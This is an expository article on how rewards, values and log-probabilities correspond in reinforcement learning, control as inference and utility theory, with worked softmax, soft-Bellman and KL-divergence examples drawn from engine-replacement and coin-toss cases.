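# Rewards, values and log-probabilities: how each can stand in for the others in control, reinforcement learning and imitation

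## Background: rewards that add and probabilities that multiply

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent acts step by step, receives a number called the reward after each action, and tries to make the total reward as large as possible. The probabilities of successive events multiply, so their logarithms add, and the logarithm of the probability of a whole sequence is, like the total reward, a sum with one term per step. Researchers use this similarity to interpret rewards and values as log-probabilities, and to give log-probabilities to a learning algorithm as if they were rewards.

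The exchange appears in several related fields, which differ mainly in what the researcher starts with. Reinforcement learning looks for a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that earns high reward, usually by trial and error in an environment whose workings the agent does not know. Imitation learning has no rewards and trains a policy to reproduce an expert's recorded behavior. Inverse reinforcement learning also starts with recorded behavior but tries to infer the reward function that would explain it.

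### Rewards, returns and values

The standard model of step-by-step decisions is the Markov decision process. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, builds it from five parts: a set of states s, a set of actions a, the probabilities P(s′|s,a) of moving to state s′ after taking action a in state s, a reward function r(s,a), and a discount factor γ, at least 0 and below 1. "Markov" means that the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier states or actions.

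Rawat's running example is a machine whose engine is either good or worn. Keeping a good engine for one period gives a reward of 1, and half the time the engine becomes worn. Keeping a worn engine gives a reward of 0.2 and leaves it worn. Replacing the engine gives a reward of −0.5, and the next period starts with a good engine. The discount factor is 0.9.

A policy π(a|s) gives the probability of each action in each state. Once the policy and the starting state are fixed, the process produces a trajectory, an alternating series of states and actions with a reward at every step. The return is the discounted sum of those rewards:

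G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Discounting keeps this sum finite when the process never ends, provided the rewards are bounded, and it makes early rewards count for more. In an example from Murphy (2024), *Reinforcement Learning*, with γ = 0.99, a single reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17. Murphy also interprets 1 − γ as the probability that the interaction ends at the next step.

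Returns are random because the policy and the environment may both involve chance, so we work with their averages. The value V(s) is the expected return from state s when the agent follows a given policy. The Q-value Q(s,a) is the expected return when the agent takes action a in state s and then follows the policy. The advantage is Q(s,a) − V(s), which averages to zero over the policy's own choices. In Rawat's comparison with chess, V is the score of a position given a player's fixed way of playing, Q is the score of the position together with the next move, and the advantage is how much better that move is than the player's usual play.

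The best policy is to keep a good engine and replace a worn one. Its value is about 5.34 in the good state and 4.31 in the worn state. Keeping a worn engine for one more period and then following the best policy has an expected value of 4.08, so the advantage of keeping it is −0.23.

Control engineers use different terms for the same set-up. They call the agent the controller and the environment the plant. Instead of maximizing rewards, they minimize costs, which are rewards with the sign reversed.

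### Log-probabilities, entropy and divergence

A log-probability is the logarithm of a probability, normally the natural logarithm, and is then measured in nats. An event that is certain has log-probability 0, an event with probability one half has −0.693, and rarer events have more negative values. In the paper that founded information theory, Shannon (1948) preferred a logarithmic measure partly because quantities that matter to engineers, such as time, bandwidth and the number of relays, tend to vary linearly with the logarithm of the number of possibilities.

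The entropy of a distribution is its expected negative log-probability, −Σ p(x) log p(x). It measures how spread out the distribution is. A fair coin has an entropy of 0.693 nats, while a coin that lands heads nine times in ten has 0.325. For a given number of outcomes, the uniform distribution has the highest entropy, and a distribution that puts all its weight on one outcome has zero entropy.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares two distributions p and q by taking the expected log-ratio under p, Σ p(x) log [p(x)/q(x)]. It is never negative, and it is zero only when p and q are equal. Its value depends on which distribution comes first, so it is not a distance in the ordinary sense. For the two coins above, Rawat obtains 0.51 nats with the fair coin first and 0.37 nats with the biased coin first.

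### Where the likeness comes from, and where it stops

Consider an engine owner who is less than perfectly consistent, and who keeps a good engine with probability 0.8 and replaces a worn one with probability 0.6. Start with a good engine and take one particular trajectory: the owner keeps the engine, it becomes worn, the owner replaces it, and the next engine is good. The probability of this trajectory is a product of four factors, two from the policy and two from the environment:

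0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 1 = 0.24

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, −0.223 − 0.693 − 0.511 + 0 = −1.427. The return of the same trajectory is also a sum over its steps, 1 + 0.9 × (−0.5) = 0.55. Any method that splits a total into the present step and everything after it can therefore work on either quantity. Most reinforcement learning methods split totals this way.

The return of 0.55 measures how good the trajectory is, while the log-probability of −1.427 measures how likely it is, and nothing in the example relates the two numbers. They also have different numbers of terms. The return has one for each of the two rewards, while the log-probability has two from the policy and two from the environment, and the agent cannot choose the environment's terms. If the environment is deterministic, its terms are all zero for any trajectory that can occur, leaving only the policy's terms.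 Random transitions need more care because the environment's terms can then be nonzero.

Discounting is another mismatch, because the return gives later rewards less weight and the log-probability has no such weights. *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (Levine, 2018) removes this mismatch with a small change to the environment that makes Murphy's second reading literally true. Every action now has probability 1 − γ of leading to a state that the process never leaves, and all the original transition probabilities are multiplied by γ. The weight γᵗ on a reward t steps away is then the probability that the process is still running.

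We still need a rule that makes better behavior more probable. Levine weights each trajectory by the exponential of its total reward, which turns the sum of rewards into a product of factors, the same form as a trajectory's probability. The effect of the exponential is easiest to see with a single decision and no later steps.

### One choice among three actions

Suppose an agent has three actions, with Q-values 2, 1 and 0. An agent that only maximizes Q always takes the first. A softmax policy instead gives each action a probability proportional to exp(Q/λ), where λ is a positive number called the temperature. With λ = 1, the exponentials are 7.389, 2.718 and 1, which sum to 11.107. Dividing each by the sum gives probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090.

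The logarithm of the sum is 2.408. This is the soft value of the choice, and for a general temperature its formula is

V = λ log Σ exp(Q/λ),

with the sum running over the actions. Mathematicians know the function as log-sum-exp. Now take the logarithms of the three probabilities: they are −0.408, −1.408 and −2.408. Each is the action's Q-value minus 2.408. The Q-values have become log-probabilities, and the only change was to subtract one number from all of them. Dai and Du (2026), in *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning*, write the general relation as

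π(a|s) = exp((Q(s,a) − V(s))/λ),

or, equivalently, λ log π(a|s) = Q(s,a) − V(s).

The soft value is larger than the largest Q-value because it in effect includes a bonus for keeping the agent's choice random. An agent following this policy would expect a Q-value of only 1.575, and the soft value adds 0.832, which is the policy's entropy multiplied by λ. Q − V in the softmax formula is therefore not the ordinary advantage, which subtracts the expected Q-value of 1.575 instead of the soft value. The ordinary advantages of the three actions are 0.425, −0.575 and −1.575, and their average under the policy is zero. Subtracting the soft value makes all three differences negative, as logarithms of probabilities below one must be.

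Lowering the temperature exaggerates the gaps between the actions, and raising it flattens them:

| Temperature λ | Probability of Q = 2 | Probability of Q = 1 | Probability of Q = 0 | Soft value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.367 | 0.332 | 0.301 | 12.019 |
| 1 | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 | 2.408 |
| 0.5 | 0.867 | 0.117 | 0.016 | 2.071 |
| 0.25 | 0.982 | 0.018 | 0.0003 | 2.005 |

At λ = 0.25 the agent almost always takes the best action, and the soft value is within 0.005 of the plain maximum. As λ goes to zero, the difference vanishes. *On the Properties of the Softmax Function with Application in Game Theory* (Gao and Pavel, 2017) shows that with n actions, the soft value is never below the maximum and never more than λ log n above it. With three actions and λ = 1, it exceeds the maximum by at most 1.099, and by that much only if all three Q-values are equal. At λ = 10 the entropy term makes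 up most of the soft value, so the soft value in the first row gives little information about the actions.

Adding the same amount to every Q-value leaves the policy unchanged. For example, adding 10 makes the Q-values 12, 11 and 10 and raises the soft value by 10, but the probabilities stay at 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. Doubling both the Q-values and the temperature also leaves the probabilities unchanged. Someone who sees only the agent's choices can therefore recover the gaps between Q-values in units of λ, but not their level or scale. Since rescaling the rewards can replace changing the temperature, Levine omits a separate temperature and lets the size of the rewards set the balance between reward and entropy.

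The softmax function is also called the Boltzmann distribution, the Gibbs map or the logit choice rule, depending on the field. Gao and Pavel trace the function to Luce and credit the name mostly to Bridle. They also warn that some authors use "softmax" for log-sum-exp. Softmax returns a list of probabilities, a softened version of picking the best action, while log-sum-exp returns a single number, a softened version of the best action's value. The meaning of λ also varies. Dai and Du use it for the temperature, but Gao and Pavel use it for the reciprocal of the temperature, so a large λ in their formulas means a nearly greedy agent. Murphy writes the temperature as τ.

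The table below pairs terms from the two vocabularies. The rows for the Q-value, the soft value and their difference hold exactly for a softmax policy over a finite set of actions. The rows for rewards and returns pair quantities that play matching roles, and these are equal only under further conditions, most importantly on how random the environment is.

| Reward side | Probability side |
|---|---|
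| Reward at one step | Log-probability of one step, times λ |
| Return, a sum over steps | Log-probability of a trajectory, times λ |
| Cost | Negative log-probability, times λ |
| Discount factor γ | Probability that the process continues |
| Q-value of an action | Log-probability before normalization, times λ |
| Soft value of a state | Logarithm of the normalizing sum, times λ |
| Q-value minus soft value | Log-probability of the action under the softmax policy, times λ |
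| Action with the highest Q-value | Most probable action |

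## Turning a utility into a log-probability, and back

The softmax policy is the best policy for an agent that values both utility and entropy, with each nat of entropy worth λ units of utility. The utility U(x) is a number measuring how desirable an outcome x is. In a single choice with no later steps, it replaces the Q-value.

### The Gibbs variational principle

Suppose there are finitely many outcomes and the agent may choose any probability distribution p over them. Let Z be the sum of exp(U(x)/λ) over all outcomes, and let p*(x) = exp(U(x)/λ)/Z. Taking the logarithm of p* and rearranging gives

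U(x) = λ log p*(x) + λ log Z.

Now average both sides under p, and add λ times the entropy of p, which is −λ Σ p(x) log p(x). The two sums of logarithms combine into a KL divergence:

E_p[U] + λH(p) = λ log Z − λ KL(p‖p*).

The agent maximizes the left side. On the right side, only the KL divergence depends on p, and it is zero when p equals p* and positive otherwise. So p* is the unique optimum, and the maximum is λ log Z, the soft value. Physicists call this the Gibbs variational principle. They write it with energies, which are utilities with the sign reversed, so the left side becomes the negative of the free energy.

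For the three actions with utilities 2, 1 and 0, and λ = 1, the identity gives:

| Policy | Expected utility | Entropy | Total | KL divergence to p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the best action | 2.000 | 0 | 2.000 | 0.408 |
| Uniform | 1.000 | 1.099 | 2.099 | 0.309 |
| Softmax | 1.575 | 0.832 | 2.408 | 0 |

In every row the total and the divergence add up to 2.408. Therefore λ times the divergence is exactly how far a policy's total falls below that of the softmax policy. At this temperature, always taking the best action falls short by more than choosing at random does. At λ = 0.25 the order reverses, with a shortfall of 0.005 for always taking the best action and 0.730 for choosing at random.

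### Starting from a reference distribution

Often the agent already has a habit or a default, described by a reference distribution p₀, and pays for departing from it. The same few lines of algebra then give

E_p[U] − λ KL(p‖p₀) = λ log Z₀ − λ KL(p‖p*),

where Z₀ = Σ p₀(x) exp(U(x)/λ) and p*(x) = p₀(x) exp(U(x)/λ)/Z₀. The optimum is the reference distribution reweighted by the exponential of the utility, which is also how a reward tilts a language model away from its original behavior. Richemond and Maginnis (2017), in *A short variational proof of equivalence between policy gradients and soft Q*, prove the identity for general probability measures, including continuous ones, under the name Donsker–Varadhan formula. (Their printed version lacks the factor of the temperature in front of the logarithm.) If p₀ is uniform over n outcomes, the penalty KL(p‖p₀) equals log n − H(p), and the entropy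 version returns with λ log n subtracted from its value.

Suppose the agent with utilities 2, 1 and 0 habitually takes the worst action, with p₀ equal to 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8. With λ = 1 the optimal probabilities are 0.408, 0.150 and 0.442, so the worst action is still the most likely. With λ = 0.25 they are 0.979, 0.018 and 0.003, so the habit has little effect.

### Must a reward be a log-probability?

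In *A conversion between utility and information*, Ortega and Braun (2009) start with a probability distribution over events, rather than a utility, and look for numbers that could serve as the events' rewards. They require the rewards to be real numbers that add over joint events, so that the reward of coffee and a croissant is the reward of coffee plus the reward of a croissant given that one has had the coffee. They also require one event to have a higher reward than another exactly when it is more probable.

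Their theorem states that the reward of an event must then be k log P, where k is any positive constant. The argument closely follows Shannon's for entropy, and Ortega and Braun (2010) give it in more detail in *An axiomatic formalization of bounded rationality based on a utility-information equivalence*. Events with equal probabilities have equal rewards by the ordering demand, so the reward is an increasing function f of the probability. Suppose n events occur in succession, each with probability p given the ones before. Their joint probability is pⁿ, and additivity gives f(pⁿ) = n f(p). For another probability q and a large n, there is a whole number m for which pⁿ lies between qᵐ and qᵐ⁺¹. Then log p / log q lies between m/n and (m+1)/n, and so does f(p)/f(q), because f is increasing. The width of this interval goes to zero as n grows, so the two ratios are equal and f is a multiple of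 the logarithm.

The proof requires events with many different probabilities. For one toss of a biased coin, any two negative numbers in the right order would meet all three conditions. The 2010 version also allows additivity to hold up to a constant. Utility then has the form α log P + β, so its zero point is arbitrary.

Most of the theorem's content is in the ordering demand, which is hard to accept for events the agent does not control. A good engine that the owner keeps for another period is equally likely to stay good or become worn, so the demand gives the two results equal rewards, even though the owner clearly prefers the good engine. Frequent mistakes are also a problem, because an owner who keeps a worn engine four times in ten would count as mildly wanting it.

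Another difficulty comes from a property that Ortega and Braun derive themselves. The reward of a combined event is again a log-sum-exp, here of the rewards of its separate parts. "I win the lottery or I lose it" therefore has reward 0, the highest possible, while winning has a very negative reward. This makes sense when the agent can choose among the parts, since a further option does no harm, but not for a gamble whose result the agent must accept.

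One of their examples shows how far such a reward can differ from success at a task. A learning agent predicts tosses of a coin that lands heads nine times in ten. Once the agent has learned the coin's bias, its expected reward per toss is minus the coin's entropy, −0.325 nats. An agent that knew the bias just as well but always announced "tails" would be right only one time in ten, yet it would get the same expected reward because its announcements are equally predictable.

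The later papers weaken or replace the demand. In 2010 Ortega and Braun called it a "teleological" interpretation, in which an event is more probable because it is more desirable. *Information, Utility & Bounded Rationality* (Ortega and Braun, 2011) restricts it to events the decision-maker can freely choose between, and reverses it for an adversary, who makes undesirable events more probable. With that restriction, the theorem describes an agent whose choice probabilities express its preferences, which is a substantial assumption.

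The 2009 paper also gives a converse, which needs no such assumption. For any desirabilities d(x) and any positive number α, αd(x) − log Σ exp(αd(x)) is the logarithm of a probability distribution that ranks the outcomes in the same order. This always works with finitely many outcomes, but with infinitely many the sum has to converge. Ortega and Braun's stated condition, that desirabilities have an upper limit, does not ensure convergence, because infinitely many equally desirable outcomes give an infinite sum. The converse gives a different distribution for each α, and it does not imply that an agent with those desirabilities behaves according to any of them.

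### Temperature as the price of changing behavior

Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, keep the logarithm but use it to measure the cost of moving to a new state of information. Their physical example is a single gas molecule in a box. Pushing the molecule into a fraction p of the volume at a constant temperature T takes work of −kT log p, where k is Boltzmann's constant, so a smaller region takes more work. They then assume that the cost of moving to a new state of information is real-valued, additive and higher for less probable events. By the same proof as before, this cost must be −λ log p.

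Log-probability now measures the effort of deciding, and the utility is given separately. Moving from the default behavior p₀ to a new distribution p takes effort λ KL(p‖p₀), so the agent must trade utility against effort, as in the reference version above. Ortega and Braun give the example of an antelope choosing which way to flee. A predator would catch it before it could compare every path.

In this account, λ converts information, measured in nats, into units of utility. *Free Energy and the Generalized Optimality Equations for Sequential Decision Making* (2012) calls its reciprocal the conversion factor between units of information and units of utility. For the agent with the bad habit, moving from the habit to the optimum at λ = 1 raises expected utility from 0.3 to 0.966 and changes its behavior by 0.373 nats. *The Two Kinds of Free Energy and the Bayesian Revolution* (2020) treats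 the same trade-off as a constrained problem, in which the agent maximizes expected utility under a limit on processing. If that limit were 0.373 nats, the constrained optimum would be the same distribution, and λ = 1 would be the rate at which expected utility rises, per nat, as the limit is raised slightly.

Ortega and Braun call the best attainable value, λ log Z₀, the certainty equivalent, meaning the sure amount worth as much as the uncertain situation. In the example, it approaches the best utility, 2, as λ approaches zero from above. It is 0.594 at λ = 1 and falls toward the habit's expected utility, 0.3, as λ grows. A negative temperature λ describes an adversary, or a pessimist who expects one. The value is 0.162 at λ = −1 and approaches the worst utility, 0, as λ approaches zero from below.

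In practice we have to fit or choose λ, because the physics does not determine its value for an antelope or a computer program. Ortega and Braun point out that a coin, a door and a train can each store one bit by their position, but doing so takes very different amounts of work. The softmax form is also not evidence that processing uses resources, since random noise in the utilities can produce the same choice probabilities.

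### Utility as code length

In information theory, an efficient code gives shorter descriptions to more probable outcomes, and the ideal length for an outcome x is −log₂ P(x) bits. *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization* (Wentworth, 2021) uses this to restate expected utility maximization. It uses a model M whose log-probabilities are αU(x) + β, where α is positive and β is set so that the probabilities sum to one. An action that raises expected utility then lowers the expected length of the world's description in a code designed for M. In Wentworth's example, the goal is to build a house, so M gives high probability to worlds that contain one, and turning a pile of lumber into a house shortens the description.

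For the utilities 2, 1 and 0 with α = 1, the three code lengths are 0.588, 2.031 and 3.473 bits. Each additional unit of utility shortens the code by 1.443 bits. The agent minimizes the expected length by making the first outcome certain, as a maximizer of expected utility would.

Wentworth then splits the expected code length into the entropy of the actual outcomes and their KL divergence from M. If the agent's actions cannot change the entropy, they can affect only the divergence, so maximizing utility means making the world resemble M as closely as possible. Without that condition, matching M may not maximize utility. Outcomes drawn from M would match it perfectly, but their average code length would be 1.201 bits, about twice that of the first outcome alone.

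Wentworth answers that any problem can be described so that the entropy stays constant. For example, if an agent can set a variable by either tossing a coin or rolling a die, the problem can be redescribed so that both always happen, both results are part of the world, and the agent chooses only which result sets the variable. The entropy is then the same for either choice. This restores the equivalence, but the target becomes a model of a larger world, with a uniform distribution over the added results. Matching M in the original problem does not become optimal.

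### Three objectives that are easy to confuse

An exchange among blog commenters shows how easily people confuse the two aims. In *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand Friston On Free Energy*, Alexander (2018) tries to understand the neuroscientist Karl Friston's theory, which expresses an organism's goals as a probability distribution over what it expects to observe. Alexander wondered what distribution could be equivalent to a goal like maximizing paperclips. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano replied that a utility U corresponds to P proportional to exp(U). Each additional paperclip might make a possible world 10% more probable or, for an agent that wants paperclips more strongly, twice as probable. If utility is the number of paperclips, these correspond to temperatures of 10.5 and 1.44. Christiano added that maximizing expected log-probability under this distribution is exactly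 the same as maximizing expected utility.

A commenter, vV_Vv, disagreed and gave an example with two states. State 0 has utility 0.001 and state 1 has utility 0. Action A leads to state 0 with probability 0.99, and action B does so with probability 0.5. Expected utility favors A, but vV_Vv calculated an expected log-probability of −2.31 for A and −0.69 for B.

The disagreement comes from the words "expected log-probability", which leave open whose expectation and whose probability. Let Q be the distribution of outcomes that an action produces. With λ = 1, the distribution P gives the two states probabilities of 0.50025 and 0.49975. In the table, higher is better:

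| Objective | Action A | Action B | Better action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility, E_Q[U] | 0.00099 | 0.00050 | A |
| Expectation of log P under the outcomes, E_Q[log P] | −0.69266 | −0.69315 | A |
| Reversed cross-entropy, E_P[log Q] | −2.306 | −0.693 | B |
| Negative KL divergence, −KL(Q‖P) | −0.637 | −0.0000001 | B |

The expectation of log P over an action's outcomes is its expected utility minus the constant log Z, so the gap between the actions is 0.00049 in both of the first two rows. Christiano's statement is correct if it refers to this expectation. The commenter's figures come from the reversed cross-entropy, which averages over P and takes the logarithm of Q. It is highest when Q equals P, and it heavily penalizes an action that makes any outcome much rarer than P does. An action certain to lead to state 0 would have the highest expected utility but a reversed cross-entropy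 of minus infinity.

The KL divergence uses the same expectation as the second row and then adds the entropy of the outcomes. Action B wins because it is a coin toss, with 0.637 nats more entropy than A, which far outweighs A's 0.00049 advantage in utility. A wins only at temperatures below about 0.00077. The reversed cross-entropy also gives a different winner at low temperatures, below about 0.00057.

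Millidge, Seth and Buckley (2021), in *Understanding the origin of information-seeking exploration in probabilistic objectives for control*, turn this contrast into a general classification. "Evidence" objectives maximize the expected log-probability of outcomes under a desired distribution, and "divergence" objectives minimize the KL divergence from it. The paper prints the desired distribution as exp(−r), but to match its description, this should be exp(r). In a simulation with a two-peaked desired distribution, the evidence objective produced one very narrow spike at the higher peak, while the divergence objective reproduced both peaks almost exactly.

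Another reader of Alexander's post asked why someone who values apples at 3 and oranges at 1 should want a 75%/25% split, when apples alone would be better. If P is 0.75 for apples and 0.25 for oranges, taking only apples is also better under the evidence objective, scoring −0.288 against −0.562 for the split. The split is better only under the divergence objective.

Millidge and colleagues see this as an advantage, because the entropy of what an agent will observe includes whatever it would learn about hidden facts, so a divergence objective encourages it to seek information. But the entropy also includes plain noise, and action B gets its full bonus for a coin toss from which the agent learns nothing. They also suggest that divergence objectives explain probability matching. If one option pays 90% of the time, many people choose it only about 90% of the time, though they would earn more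 by always choosing it. But if utility is the chance of payment, 0.9 or 0.1, a softmax policy gives a 90%/10% split only at a temperature of 0.364. At other temperatures people would still mix the options, but in different proportions.

Christiano agreed that his formula favors actions that generate a lot of entropy, and suggested counting only the randomness of the agent's own choices. The exponential then applies to the expected utility of each action instead of the utility of each outcome. In the example, actions A and B have probabilities proportional to exp(0.00099/λ) and exp(0.0005/λ). B no longer gains from its uncertain result, so A is more probable at every positive temperature.

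### What the conversion leaves free

As with Q-values, adding a constant to every utility leaves the distribution unchanged. It also doesn't affect the choice between actions under any of the objectives above.

In the standard account of expected utility, published in 1944, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern measure utilities through preferences between lotteries. These preferences don't fix the utilities' scale or zero point. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), a traveler likes Cardiff best and Amsterdam least, and is indifferent between Bangkok and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. Utilities of 0 for Amsterdam, 0.75 for Bangkok and 1 for Cardiff describe these preferences, and so do 1, 4 and 5, because multiplying every utility by the same positive number and adding a constant changes no choice between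 lotteries.

At λ = 1, the first set of utilities gives Amsterdam, Bangkok and Cardiff probabilities of 0.171, 0.363 and 0.466, while the second gives 0.013, 0.265 and 0.721. The second set gives the first distribution only at a temperature four times as high. Both sets fit the traveler's preferences between lotteries equally well, so those preferences cannot show which distribution is right. This does not matter when actions are ranked by the expectation of log P, because rescaling the utilities does not change the ranking. But under the KL divergence, or for an agent that follows a softmax policy, the scale determines how often the traveler ends up in Amsterdam.

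## Values over time as log-probabilities of future success

In a single choice, the agent knows the utility of each option in advance. In a sequence of choices, the value of an action also depends on chance events and on what the agent does later. Researchers extend the conversion to sequences by treating success as an event and computing its probability. They call this control as inference because they replace the question of which action is best with the question of which action the agent probably took, given that it succeeded at every step.

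### Success as an event

Levine adds one yes-or-no variable to each step of a Markov decision process. Levine calls it the optimality variable, but "success" is easier to remember. Given the state and the action, success has probability

P(success|s,a) = exp(r(s,a)/λ).

With λ = 1, a step with reward 0 always succeeds, and a step with reward −1 succeeds with probability 0.368. Probabilities cannot exceed one, so the rewards must be zero or negative. If the rewards have an upper bound, we can meet this condition by subtracting the bound from every reward. When all trajectories have the same number of steps, this shifts every return by the same amount, so the differences between returns stay the same. Levine also gives a version that treats exp(r/λ) as a weight instead of a probability, which allows rewards of any sign and leaves the calculations unchanged.

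Nothing in the environment corresponds to the success variable. As Rawat notes, the exponential is a modeling assumption, and researchers choose it because it makes the result match reinforcement learning with an entropy bonus. Under this assumption, the probability of succeeding at every step of a trajectory is exp(R/λ), where R is the total undiscounted reward.

Suppose the agent follows some default policy, such as choosing at random, and we learn that it succeeded at every step. By Bayes' rule, each trajectory's probability is now proportional to its original probability times exp(R/λ), where R is the trajectory's total reward. This has the same form as the reweighted reference distribution for a single choice, with trajectories as the outcomes and R as the utility.

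### Working backward from the end

A long problem has too many trajectories to list, but we can compute the probabilities one step at a time, starting from the last. Let β(s,a) be the probability of success at this step and all later ones after taking action a in state s. Let β(s) be the same probability before the agent has picked an action. At the last step β(s,a) is just exp(r(s,a)/λ). At earlier steps,

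β(s,a) = exp(r(s,a)/λ) Σ P(s′|s,a) β(s′),

β(s) = Σ π₀(a|s) β(s,a),

where π₀ is the default policy. Levine calls these numbers backward messages. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each action, given success from here on:

π(a|s) = π₀(a|s) β(s,a)/β(s).

Successes at earlier steps make no difference, because in a Markov process the current state already contains everything relevant about the past.

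If we define Q(s,a) = λ log β(s,a) and V(s) = λ log β(s), the formula for β(s) becomes V = λ log Σ π₀ exp(Q/λ), which is the soft value with a reference policy. V(s) is therefore λ times the log-probability of future success from state s for an agent that follows the default policy π₀ rather than the improved policy π.

Levine assumes a uniform default policy and drops its factor of 1/A, where A is the number of actions. This gives the plain soft value, λ log Σ exp(Q/λ). *What Information Buys in Active Inference* (2026) keeps the factor. If every state has A actions, dropping the factor raises V by λ log A for each remaining decision and leaves the policy unchanged.

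If the number of actions varies, the factor does affect the policy. *A Theoretical Connection Between Statistical Physics and Reinforcement Learning* (Rahme and Adams, 2019) gives an example with three possible first actions. After action 1 the agent has two options, each ending with a reward of 1. After action 2 it has one option, which ends with a reward of 1, and after action 3 it has one option, which ends with a reward of 0. Without the factor and with λ = 1, the weights of the three actions are 2e, e and 1, so their probabilities are 0.594, 0.297 and 0.109. Action 1 is twice as likely as action 2 only because there are two ways to succeed after it. Rahme and Adams interpret this as a preference for states that leave many good trajectories open. With the factor, the probabilities are 0.422, 0.422 and 0.155, so the preference disappears.

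### Exact agreement in deterministic environments

If each action has only one possible next state, the sum over next states has one term, and its logarithm is

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + V(s′).

This is the Bellman equation for optimal values, except that V is a soft maximum over actions instead of a hard one.

The relation between log-probabilities and values now extends to whole trajectories. At each step, λ log π(a|s) = Q(s,a) − V(s) = r(s,a) + V(s′) − V(s). When we add these up along a trajectory, every V except the one at the start cancels:

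λ log P(trajectory) = R − V(s₀).

In the example from Rahme and Adams, without the factor 1/A, the soft value of the starting state is log(3e + 1) = 2.214. Each of the three trajectories with a reward of 1 has a log-probability of −1.214, and the trajectory with a reward of 0 has a log-probability of −2.214.

Rahme and Adams use the exponential of the soft value, Z(s) = exp(V(s)/λ), which physicists call a partition function. In a deterministic environment, Z obeys a linear equation, Z(s) = Σ exp(r(s,a)/λ) Z(s′), so linear algebra is enough to find it. The derivative of log Z with respect to 1/λ is the expected return without the entropy bonus. In the example, this return is 0.891, and the remaining 1.324 of the soft value is the entropy of the trajectories.

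The sum that defines Z can be infinite if trajectories can go on forever. Rahme and Adams prevent this by subtracting a fixed penalty from the reward at each step. If no step has a positive reward and no state has more than d actions, any penalty above λ log d is enough. Unlike discounting, the penalty does not depend on the order in which rewards arrive.

The agreement is also no longer exact if γ is the probability that the process continues, as in Levine's version of discounting. The process then ends at a random time, even if everything else in the environment is deterministic.

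### Why random environments make the agent reckless

When the next state is random, the backward calculation gives

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + λ log E[exp(V(s′)/λ)].

The ordinary Bellman equation has the expected value E[V(s′)] in place of the last term. The logarithm of the expected exponential is at least as large as E[V(s′)], and strictly larger if the possible next states differ in value.

Suppose λ = 1 and the agent can take a sure reward of 1, or toss a fair coin for +3 or −3. The coin toss has a mean of 0, but its score is log(½e³ + ½e⁻³) = 2.31. If the agent chooses between the two options with equal probability, then the probability that it chose the coin toss, given success, is 0.787.

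To see why, subtract 3 from the rewards so that their exponentials are probabilities. The sure option then succeeds with probability 0.135. The gamble always succeeds if the agent wins the coin toss and almost never if the agent loses, so it succeeds with probability 0.501. If 500 agents take each option, about 251 gamblers and 68 of the others succeed, so most of the successful agents gambled. Gambling is still bad advice for the next agent, because selecting successful agents favors those that were lucky as well as those that chose well.

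Conditioning on success also changes the apparent odds of the coin. Among the gamblers who succeeded, 99.8% had won the toss. With those odds, the expected reward is 2.985, and the KL divergence from the true odds is 0.676. The difference is 2.31, the gamble's score. So the score is correct for an agent that can change the coin's odds but loses one unit of reward per nat of KL divergence. Levine explains the error as an assumption that the agent has some control over the environment. Rahme and Adams describe an agent that believes it can choose any possible transition if it gives up reward equal to the transition's negative log-probability.

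That penalty is small even for rare events. A gamble with a one-in-a-thousand chance of +10, and a reward of −100 otherwise, has a mean of −99.89 but a score of 3.09, so it also scores higher than the sure reward of 1. Increasing the loss from a hundred to a million has almost no effect on the score.

Lowering the temperature makes the problem worse. The coin toss scores 2.83 at λ = 0.25 and approaches 3 as λ goes to zero. It scores less than the sure reward only at temperatures above about 4.16. An agent with a temperature near zero is close to optimal in a deterministic environment, but in a random one it acts as if every chance event will turn out as well as possible.

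When the next states have similar values, the error is small, roughly the variance of V(s′) divided by 2λ. Suppose the engine owner has two decisions left, with no discounting and λ = 1. At the last decision, the soft value is 1.201 with a good engine and 0.603 with a worn one. If the owner keeps a good engine now, the expected value of the next state is 0.902, while the log of the expected exponential of that value is 0.946. The apparent probability that the engine stays good rises from 0.5 to 0.645.

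Dai and Du describe the pessimistic counterpart, in which an adversary shifts the transitions toward bad states and incurs the same kind of penalty. The last term of the backup becomes −λ log E[exp(−V(s′)/λ)], which gives −2.31 for the coin toss.

### Holding the environment fixed

Conditioning on success should change the agent's choices but not the environment's probabilities. Levine achieves this with variational inference, which approximates a complicated distribution with the closest member of a simpler family. Here the complicated distribution is the distribution of trajectories given success, and the simpler family contains only the trajectory distributions that some policy could produce in the real environment.

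Let q be one of these distributions and p₀ the distribution under the default policy. The identity for a single choice with a reference distribution gives

λ log P(success) ≥ E_q[R] − λ KL(q‖p₀).

The two sides differ by λ times the KL divergence from q to the distribution given success. Since q and p₀ have the same transition probabilities, these cancel in the log-ratio, leaving only the policies. With a uniform default policy, the right side is, apart from a constant, the expected sum of

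r(s,a) + λH(π(·|s))

over all steps. The agent now gets an entropy bonus for the randomness of its own choices but none for the randomness of the environment. Christiano suggested the same restriction for single choices.

We can maximize this sum by starting from the last step and working backward, using the Gibbs variational principle in each state. The results are the soft Bellman equations:

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γE[V(s′)],

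V(s) = λ log Σ exp(Q(s,a)/λ),

π(a|s) = exp((Q(s,a) − V(s))/λ).

The discount factor is now only a multiplier, because the chance of the process ending is one of the probabilities we hold fixed. Reinforcement learning with this objective is called maximum-entropy reinforcement learning. The coin toss now scores 0, its mean, and the agent gambles with probability 0.269 instead of 0.787.

After this repair, V is only a lower bound on λ times the log-probability of success, where before the two were equal. In the coin example, without the factor for the default policy, the exact quantity is 2.548 and the soft value is 1.313. The two agree only if chance events make no difference to later success. For single actions, λ log π(a|s) = Q(s,a) − V(s) still holds exactly. For a whole trajectory without discounting, the sum of λ log π(a|s) is now R − V(s₀) minus the agent's luck, which is the total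 of V(s′) − E[V(s′)] over the steps.

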